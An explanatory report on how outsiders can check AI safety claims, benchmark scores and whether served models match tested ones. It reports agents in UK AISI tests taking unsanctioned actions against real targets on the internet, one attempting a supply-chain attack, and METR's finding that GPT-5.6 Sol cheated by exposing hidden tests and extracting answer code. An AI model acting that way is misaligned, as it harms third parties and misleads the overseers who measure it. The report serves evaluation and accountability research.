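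Anthropic has published few absolute rates for Fable 5. The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a commentary on the launch, gives the company's figure that fewer than 5% of sessions switched to another model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's own testing, but it does not give the rate before or after. The model's name stayed the same after the 7 August update, so outsiders could check the claim only if they had sent the model a set of biology questions before the update and could send them again.

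Anthropic's price list gives further indirect evidence of its classifiers' error rates. The company charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, in categories where it measures few false alarms. In September 2026 it charged for biology refusals but not for cybersecurity ones. These charges therefore depend on error rates that customers cannot see.

### What government testers receive

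Government testers have had much deeper access. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began attacking OpenAI's biology safeguards in May 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute received unreleased versions of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse, and models without some of their usual restrictions. Its testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, a model that checks conversations for misuse. OpenAI also suspended the system that bans suspicious accounts and switched off selected protections so the testers could examine the others separately.

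Anthropic gave similar access to UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists early classifiers, design documents and model versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected. The testers could see the classifier's scores directly. They could also send the same request with the classifier on and off to see whether the model itself would have refused, which ordinary users cannot do.

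OpenAI and Anthropic changed their systems in response to this testing. UK AISI's work with OpenAI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, enforcement and classifier training. One attack by government testers led Anthropic to redesign the structure of its safeguards instead of blocking that single attack. CAISI also found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

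The public learns much less, because both accounts come from the companies and neither includes error rates. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after a suspension in June 2026, it reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but it did not give CAISI's results.

Private testers face limits on what they may publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company reviews and approves testers' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Its sample contract treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, though a tester would often need to quote them to show that a safeguard failed.

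### The runs of 25–28 July 2026

Testing with classifiers off has its own dangers. In July 2026 UK AISI was measuring how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks, using several models in 122 runs over four days. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet aimed at real people and organisations, 19 in total by UK AISI's count. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour.

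Two decisions by the institute made this possible. OpenAI (2026) explains that UK AISI had switched off the cybersecurity classifiers to measure what the models could do, and had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. The instructions specified which networks the agents could attack, but not how they could use the open internet. Two of the 19 actions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest from another company's models.

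In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. The agent created an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and approached the maintainer of an open-source project. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the institute's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

About one in 12 of these runs went outside its limits, which is strong evidence that a government laboratory can lose control of a test. The runs are weaker evidence against letting outsiders test classifiers, because a tester who questions a chatbot with its filter off receives text, whereas these agents had hacking tools and an internet connection. The institute could have kept the classifiers off and blocked internet access, although the test would then have been less realistic.

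Isolation can also fail. In a separate case, the security firm Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open and a model broke into a real website. OpenAI has since announced a review of how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, which may make such access harder to get.

### Does publishing a classifier help people evade it?

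The testers' results support the companies' case for secrecy. OpenAI says that seeing the monitor's reasoning and being exempt from account bans helped UK AISI find failures that ordinary attackers would have struggled to reach. Towards the end of the project, finding a universal attack also set off many alerts, which would normally lead to a ban, but someone practising on a downloaded copy would not set off any.

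But the same access let UK AISI find the faults, which internal testing had missed, so that OpenAI could fix them. Outside testing does not always catch such faults either. According to Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and private firms helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. Within three days of the release, the US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the safeguards.

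The government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often, but Anthropic has not said by how much.

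Both arguments are stronger for some of the things a company could release than for others. Weights and live scores would help an attacker most, which is a good reason to limit them to vetted testers. The rules are less sensitive, and Anthropic has already published a detailed list of the cybersecurity tasks that Fable 5's classifiers should block or allow. The list includes debugging and log analysis among the benign uses, so an outsider can send a few thousand such requests and count how many come back marked "cyber".

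False-alarm rates are even less sensitive, because knowing that a classifier wrongly refuses one harmless request in 2,000 does not help anyone get a harmful one past it. Companies could publish that rate for each category, with a dated version number and the results on a public dataset such as WildChat, without revealing how the classifier works.

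## Benchmark scores that depend on who runs the test

An outsider can send public requests to a live classifier and count the refusals without the company's help. Tests of what a model can do are harder to repeat, because the score also depends on the harness that connects the model to the test. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds reasoning tests, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through two harnesses on the same hidden set of puzzle games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports best scores of 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models.

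The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of two-dimensional games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of moves a player needs with the number human testers needed, so a model that finishes every game but takes more moves than the testers still loses marks.

### What each harness keeps between moves

The harness calls the model once for every move. It sends a text version of the screen, the model returns a move after hidden reasoning, and the harness passes that move to the game. The model has no information from earlier calls unless the harness supplies it.

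With the Standard harness, the model writes notes on what to remember and gets them back with the next call, but not the reasoning that led to them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes a second loss in the official harness of that time. Once a game's history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part, so the model also lost the record of its early moves.

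The Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning from one call to the next. When the conversation gets too long, a step called compaction replaces the older material with a shorter version. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Compaction*, the company's servers can do this and return an encrypted item that people are not meant to read. The harness sends the item back with its next request, and the servers use it to continue.

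The adapter carries Astra's conclusions over from one move to the next. For example, if Astra concludes on its twelfth move that the guards in a maze never cross blue tiles, it still has that conclusion on the thirteenth, whereas under the Standard harness it has to write the conclusion down or work it out again. This difference affected scores more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% through the Standard harness at maximum effort.

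The adapter also leaves less for outsiders to read. ARC Prize publishes replays of the games, and in one, Astra's note for turn 5 records its position and that it is facing west and carrying nothing. Readers can compare such notes with the moves that followed. Nobody outside OpenAI can make that comparison with the reasoning that the adapter preserves, and ARC Prize says that it cannot see that reasoning either.

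| Part of the test | Can an outsider read it? | Can an outsider rerun it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harness code and model settings | Yes | Yes |
| Public games | Yes | Yes, with a key from ARC Prize |
| Hidden games behind the 62.7% and 99.9% | No | No |
| Notes the model writes for itself | Yes, in published replays | Yes, but the model may write different notes |
| Hidden reasoning kept between calls | No | Only through OpenAI's service |
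| Compaction | No | Only through OpenAI's service |

ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* explains how to do such a rerun. The outsider downloads the harness, enters one key for ARC Prize's game server and another for the model's provider, and chooses a game and a model. The harness trims long answers before sending them to ARC Prize but keeps the full versions on the outsider's computer, so whoever runs the test has a more complete record than anyone who sees only the online scorecard.

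A rerun on the public games could show only whether the gap between the harnesses appears there too. The score might also change if OpenAI changed how compaction works, even with the same harness code.

Cost is another obstacle. Astra's runs on the hidden games cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, and neither document explains the difference. The foundation runs each setting only once. Astra scored 35.2% through the Standard harness with no reasoning effort but 17.5% with low effort, and a reader can't tell from single runs whether that odd result is chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

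### Which of the two scores to use

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair comparison because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. It also wants to measure the model, not the ingenuity of the people who built software around it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in testing with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness hand-built for one game scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

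OpenAI objects that a bare interface tests a product nobody uses. It trains its models to keep their reasoning, and ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex both keep it. When OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compaction for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. Neither setting contains any knowledge of the games, so the Duke example does not count against them.

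Both sides have a point, because the two scores are useful for different purposes. The adapter score is more informative for someone choosing a model to work on long tasks through OpenAI's service, but someone comparing Astra with a rival should use the Standard score unless the rival was also tested with its own maker's memory features. ARC Prize now reports both scores, with labels.

The launch publicity left out the harness labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its earlier coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. In a like-for-like comparison, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Other companies' models also gain from custom harnesses. According to TNW, one built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

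TNW also reports Fortune's finding that five numbers in OpenAI's launch post changed after publication. The ARC-AGI-3 score had changed earlier, from 98.6% in the draft for journalists to almost 100% in the post. The probable reason is visible in ARC Prize's table, which lists 98.6% for Astra at maximum effort through the adapter and 99.9% at the "high" setting two steps below. OpenAI seems to have switched to the best of six results. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back across archived copies from the same day and later versions, and no outside table exists for that figure. Two Stanford researchers quoted by TNW could not find the number of test questions in OpenAI's documentation.

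### What open harnesses leave closed

ARC Prize's harness runs one family of games, while general-purpose open harnesses let an outsider run hundreds of tests. The two best known are UK AISI's Inspect and EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness.

Inspect divides a test into a set of questions, a procedure for putting them to the model, and a scorer. The procedure can include tools and many rounds of conversation. Inspect logs the messages, tool calls and scores from every attempt, so users can later apply a different scorer without calling the model again.

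The lm-evaluation-harness keeps each test's prompt wording and scoring rule in a file that anyone can read. For multiple-choice questions, it can either search the model's written answer for a letter or compare the probabilities the model assigns to each option. The second method needs probabilities that hosted chat services usually do not return. An outsider can use it on a downloaded model but has to rely on written answers for a hosted one, so two scores on the same questions may come from different procedures.

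Both harnesses record what they sent and what came back. Their logs can't include any instructions or filters the company added on its own servers, or the reasoning it withheld, so even a complete published Inspect log documents only part of the exchange.

Agents add a further difficulty because companies often test them in their own harnesses. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for ten security features in 40 coding-agent harnesses. In 112 of the 400 cases, they could not determine whether the feature was present, and these cases were more common in closed-source products. An outside body can avoid the developers' harnesses by giving every model the same one, as the Center for AI Safety does in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Its scores are comparable with one another but won't necessarily match the figures that companies report from harnesses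 tuned to their own models. When outsiders do rebuild the original conditions, their results can closely match the original ones, as Mavrin's did for the downloadable gpt-oss-20b.

### Three estimates from one set of runs

Some disputes about a score are over what to count as a success, not over the harness. An outsider needs the transcripts to judge them.

In 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the set has more than 100 tasks, which take a skilled person from a few minutes to a day. METR uses the results to estimate a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

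Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same harness. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task Sol concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

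| How METR treated cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

A made-up example shows how the rule can have such a large effect. Suppose Sol tries a long task ten times, solves it honestly twice, cheats four times and fails four times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if METR drops the cheating attempts, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last passes the 50% mark. A few such tasks can move the whole estimate because the set has few tasks of that length.

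Transformer notes that a horizon of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A horizon of 270 hours would have put it far ahead of both. METR does not consider any of the three values robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

METR published all three values, so readers can see how much the result depends on the rule. But they can't apply a rule of their own. A reader who would accept a shortcut that a human programmer would also have taken, but reject the theft of an answer key, would need to check each attempt. Only METR can do this, because its post describes a few examples and does not include the transcripts.

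A new run would not replace METR's original run. METR believes that the wording of the prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so a second run could contain a different amount of cheating. METR also had access to Sol's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers), which ordinary customers do not get and which can reveal cheating that otherwise looks like honest work.

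METR may not have been able to decide alone whether to publish the transcripts, because it worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions and that it may freely publish anything that relied only on information that is now public. Transcripts containing raw reasoning would probably not qualify. By contrast, ARC Prize publishes the models' outputs and individual task scores from the public parts of its two earlier benchmarks. Anyone can rescore those outputs, though the results are only meaningful if the records are genuine.

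### How errors in the questions come to light

Even a faithful rerun with full transcripts will repeat any mistakes in the test itself. In 2026, two coding benchmarks with public questions and a mathematics benchmark with private questions all turned out to contain many mistakes.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each taken from a real bug report in an open-source project. The model sees the report and the code, and it passes if its repair satisfies tests it does not see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidates. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second review of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of them had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

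The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the problem description. One problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are labels that specify the kind of data a function expects. Its tests import a function named "get_annotation", but the description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for extra features. In one case, the original fix repaired three bugs and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

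The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, and it comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every sound problem and failed all the faulty ones would score about 84%, which left very little room for honest improvement on the best published score at the time, 80.9%.

Anyone with enough skilled engineers could have found these faults, because the reports, repairs and tests are all public. Finding them still took until February 2026, a year and a half after the release. Publishing a test does not ensure that anyone will check it. But once OpenAI named the faulty problems in its post, readers could check them in the public files without having to trust a company whose own models compete on the benchmark.

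OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks. Outsiders complained almost at once that many of its tests were too lax. Later in the year OpenAI checked the benchmark itself and withdrew the recommendation, as it explains in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined these under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers reviewed each task separately. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates from these counts that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither count would include any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag.

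The agents judged 531 tasks sound, but the best model had passed 80.3% of the benchmark, or about 587 tasks. By their count, it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, though OpenAI does not point this out. Lax tests explain some of these passes, since they can accept an incomplete repair, but the agents named them as the main fault in only about 30 tasks. In the others, the model must have met requirements that were missing from the task description or contradicted it, whether by luck, by following the project's conventions or by already knowing the answer.

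There is evidence that some models did have the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings. It had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Finding this required looking at how the agents reached their solutions, because a list of passes and failures would not have shown it.

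FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, is mostly private. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version, which it said addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch and the mathematicians it hired to write and review the problems could read the questions and answers. Outsiders could not, so they could not have found most of those errors.

OpenAI could also have noticed mistakes. It paid for the original set of 300 problems and, according to a statement by Epoch in early 2025, could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a smaller set that Epoch held back. Its competitors could not. A company that can read the questions has an advantage even if it never trains on them, because it can learn which kinds of problem its model needs to practise. None of this shows that OpenAI misused its access, but outsiders can't rule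 that out from the scores.

According to TNW, OpenAI's launch post for Astra first listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on FrontierMath, then at 78%, then at 83%. A university researcher could not rerun the private problems to find out which figure was right, and would have to ask Epoch or one of the companies.

### Contamination as an argument for secret tests

The audit that found the faults in SWE-bench Verified also produced evidence for keeping questions private. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash and check what they had memorized from the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fixes or exact details of some problems. Given only a problem's ID number, Gemini reproduced details of both the description and the fix.

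This part of the audit used ordinary conversations, so an outsider could repeat it for as long as the companies offer those models. Another part relied on GPT-5.2's private reasoning, which OpenAI could read but outsiders could not. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included, from memory, the software version that introduced the parameter, but an outsider would have seen only a correct answer.

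This kind of memorization inflates scores and also hides a test's faults, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a faulty test that a careful programmer would fail. This is a strong argument for keeping questions private. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write from scratch and do not publish.

A test of a hosted model can't stay completely private, since the questions must be sent to the company's servers. ARC Prize calls its leaderboard set "semi-private" for this reason and requires companies to agree not to retain the questions. Still, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges that the hidden tasks of its previous benchmark carry some risk of leakage. Outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept its promise. Sealed hardware might one day hide the questions from the company.

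ARC Prize also compares each model's scores on public and hidden tasks, because a model that had memorised the public ones should do unusually well on them. For ARC-AGI-3, this check could easily miss a modest amount of leakage, because ARC Prize accepts a difference of up to 15 percentage points when it verifies an outside submission. The limit was 3 points for the previous benchmark. It is higher for ARC-AGI-3 partly because the public games are harder than the hidden ones.

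FrontierMath's error rate shows how secrecy lets mistakes go unnoticed. If 42% of its problems needed correction, the people who wrote the test could not check it adequately on their own. The risk of questions leaking into training data is no reason to exclude independent reviewers who have no model to train. A benchmark's owner could show them the questions under a confidentiality agreement and publish the number of errors they find. The owner can also withhold the questions from funders. ARC Prize takes money from AI companies too, but it lists its donors and says that none of them gets privileged access to the hidden sets.

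Contamination is a weaker reason for withholding transcripts. Transcripts normally contain the questions, but that justifies keeping them private only while the test is in use. ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year, and an organisation that replaces its questions that often could publish the old ones with every model's answers. Outsiders would have to wait a year or more, but they could then look for faulty questions and rescore the results under their own rules.

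## Whether the model tested is the model being served

Benchmark scores and safety findings describe the system that someone tested. An auditor might find a month before release that a model reliably refuses dangerous requests, and later need to know whether the public is using the same model. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that with hosted systems the auditor usually can't find out, because a company can change almost everything about the system without changing the model's name.

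### Referential security

In ordinary software, a security finding comes with an identifier for the software it applies to. An entry in the CVE list, a public register of software flaws, lists the affected versions of a program, and a hash identifies one exact file. The name of a hosted AI model doesn't identify an exact version in this way, because the company's servers use it only to decide where to send a request.

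Ristea and Mavroudis define the problem formally. A "resolution", r, maps an identifier i, such as "gpt-4o", to a configuration, which includes the weights, system prompt, filters, serving software and anything else that could affect the behaviour under test. If the company has withdrawn the model, r(i) is empty. The resolution is stable over a context C (a period, a country or a group of users) if i maps to the same configuration throughout C. A safety claim is "bound" if its identifier still maps to a configuration and the resolution is stable across every context in which people want to rely on the claim. An unbound claim may be true of the system the auditor tested, but nobody can use the identifier to find that system.

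Three groups depend on bound claims. Researchers who repeat an experiment and get a different result need to know whether the original was wrong, their method differs or the model has changed. Regulators who have certified a model need to know when the certificate stops applying. Otherwise they have to repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every use as possibly uncertified. Customers who get a model through another hosting company need to know whether tests of the original apply to their version.

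The "system_fingerprint" field in OpenAI's API offers some help, as OpenAI describes it as identifying the configuration that served a request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints for six model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They used one account and kept the prompt and settings the same, so any variation came from OpenAI's side. Requests to each name returned many different fingerprints. The dated version gpt-4o-2024-05-13 varied least, with 37, and its most common fingerprint appeared in only 18.8% of responses. Requests to gpt-4.1 returned 223 different fingerprints.

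An auditor therefore can't use the field to confirm that a model is unchanged. But the results don't show that OpenAI changed the model 223 times, because OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the field means, and servers with the same weights could have different fingerprints. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found no lasting change in the output probabilities of gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025, yet requests to the same model name returned 129 fingerprints the following spring. The periods differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the variation in fingerprints may have little effect on the answers. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and omits it from its newer API.

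### What can change behind the name

A company can change a model's weights without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Users noticed that the model had become unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed the update within four days. A company can also keep the weights but store them at lower numerical precision (quantisation), which saves memory and computing time but slightly alters the output.

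Changes to the system prompt can matter just as much. In three incidents in 2025, xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with modified system prompts. xAI and its staff blamed the incidents on rogue employees or a bad update. Companies also retrain the classifiers attached to a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filter.

Routing can change which model or machine answers a request. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that the same downloadable model has also performed differently at different hosting companies, probably because they differ in numerical precision, serving software and the template that formats each conversation.

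### Why identical requests can get different answers

Answers also vary when nobody has changed anything, and much of this variation is deliberate. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the server picks one partly at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1 the server picks tokens according to the model's probabilities, and at 0 it takes the most likely token.

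Temperature 0 should give the same answer every time, but on commercial services it often doesn't. One reason is that computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With rounding to three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 after each addition, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up.

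A processor that adds the same numbers in the same order rounds them the same way, so rounding alone does not explain why two runs differ. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits the rest of the explanation to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. A server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions, so someone's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

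Rounding differences change the probabilities only slightly and usually don't affect the text. But if "large" has a probability of 30.01% and "big" has 30.00%, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* found that such divergences were rare in thousands of answers from OpenAI's API with fixed random seeds, and that they clustered at a few positions in the text.

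Engineers can remove this source of variation. Thinking Machines Lab has published routines whose results do not depend on the batch size, though they run more slowly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) also describes LLM-42, a system that enforces identical output only for the requests that need it, which limits the slowdown when few do. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that higher-precision arithmetic makes results more stable too. A company could use these methods to offer auditors a repeatable mode, but outsiders can't add one to the company's servers.

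### A drop from 92% to 89%

Suppose a model answers 460 of 500 test questions correctly in March (92%) and 445 in June (89%). If the questions are a random sample, the standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.92 × 0.08/500 + 0.89 × 0.11/500), or about 1.9 percentage points. The drop is about 1.6 standard errors. An unchanged model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, so the scores alone can't show that the model changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of three points, an outside tester would need about 1,500 questions in each run.

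If both runs used the same questions, comparing individual answers can reveal more than comparing totals. Suppose 20 questions went from right to wrong and five went from wrong to right. Chance alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 250 times. That would be strong evidence of a change, though the change might be in the grader or the harness rather than the model. Equal scores don't prove that the model is the same, because a different model could also score 92% while missing different questions.

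### Comparing samples of text

Outsiders can detect more by comparing the text itself. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced the method that later studies usually use as a baseline. The tester sends the same prompts repeatedly to the service and to a reference, then checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model. For a downloadable model, the reference can be a copy on the tester's own computer. For a closed model, it has to be answers saved earlier. An auditor with early access could therefore save several answers to each prompt and compare them with the public model's answers on release day.

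The test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both have the same token. It adds the average similarity within the reference sample to the average within the service's sample, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two samples. If the models are the same, the result should be close to zero. For example, if answers from the same source match in 12 positions on average but answers from different sources match in 9, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To see whether chance could explain a 6, the tester shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

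Gao and colleagues tried this on models altered by lower numerical precision or by watermarking, which hides a pattern in the text to mark it as machine-written. They used 25 prompts from Wikipedia and an average of ten answers per prompt. The test's median power, its chance of detecting a real alteration, was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, a common and mild form of quantisation.

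In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints, each one company's service for one of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, even though the researchers accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit versions as genuine. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from the real Llama 3 8B about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

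Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this connection, and the code is public. A service that fails the test is not necessarily worse, because the measured differences were only moderately related to differences in accuracy on a coding test.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to offer well-known companies' models. One service's "GPT-5" gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed statistically from the official model's. According to the paper, a pass would not certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

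### Token probabilities and near-ties

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues showed that these probabilities allow a much cheaper test. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the probabilities. They repeat this, average the values for each token, and compare the averages from two periods. In experiments on small models, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the 2024 test.

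They then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four affected downloadable models, whose users might expect a host to serve the published weights unaltered. None affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

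Without the companies' help, the researchers couldn't tell new weights from new hardware or software. One of the 37 changes was probably only a superficial one in how the service converts text into tokens and back. The method also can't be used on most services, because it needs probabilities and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned them. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the researchers' one-token requests there.

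Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detect model changes without token probabilities by using prompts for which the two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, small rounding differences make such a prompt return sometimes one token and sometimes the other, which helps the tester find it. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, so that the prompt returns the same token every time. Their mathematical analysis shows that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change vanishes if one token clearly leads but grows without limit if two are tied.

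The tester sends short random prompts three times each, keeps five that give varying answers, and samples each of those 50 times as a reference. Later checks sample each prompt three times. If two answers are equally likely, all three samples will match a quarter of the time by chance, so the researchers averaged over the prompts and counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers could not see the model's first token. They also chose inexpensive endpoints, so their results provide little evidence about the most expensive models, which often hide their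 reasoning.

### Where the tests fail

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that lower precision can be very hard to detect from text. The classifiers they trained to distinguish a model's normal output from its quantised output were right about half the time, no better than guessing. On smaller models, the 2024 test had a power below 20% and usually near 5%, the rate at which it would flag an honest service by chance. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much, since models gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5% of the time.

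Honest companies also differ in their temperature, default system prompt and penalties for repeating words. A test based on one setup may give a false positive for a company that uses another, but adjusting the test to accept every legitimate setup may cause it to miss real substitutions. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured the second problem in *API-TAIL*, a company preprint, by simulating a service that secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of requests. After they adjusted the 2024 test to accept 16 to 18 legitimate setups, its power to detect the substitution with 200 requests was zero.

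Their own method uses a copy of the advertised model to calculate how improbable each answer is. For each token, it subtracts the improbability the model would predict on average from the actual improbability. It adds these differences over the whole answer and divides by their standard deviation. It then adjusts a single temperature for all the answers together, which accounts for many of the differences between legitimate setups. An answer still more than three standard deviations above the expected value counts as suspicious, and the service fails if it has more suspicious answers than legitimate setups usually produce.

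With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons. It wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of audits. However, with long answers, it almost always missed an older Qwen model served from the developer's own platform. One host openly adds its own system prompt, and the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on GPT or Claude.

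All these tests are weaker against a company that recognises the tester's prompts. Cai and colleagues describe a service that answers known benchmark questions with the genuine model and everything else with a cheaper one. As a partial defence, Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some test prompts secret and publishing the rest so that others can repeat the check. If the answers to the secret prompts change but the answers to the public ones don't, the company may have adapted to the public test. They concede that this cannot prove a model's identity to someone who distrusts the company, and recommend signed statements from sealed hardware for that purpose.

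### Updates and retirement

Companies have good reasons to update their models often. Ristea and Mavroudis list maintenance, safety improvements, managing demand and gradual releases, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues add fixes for new jailbreaks. As with Perspective API, these reasons justify the updates but not making them without notice. Together AI's changelog shows that a company can update its models and publish the dates of the changes.

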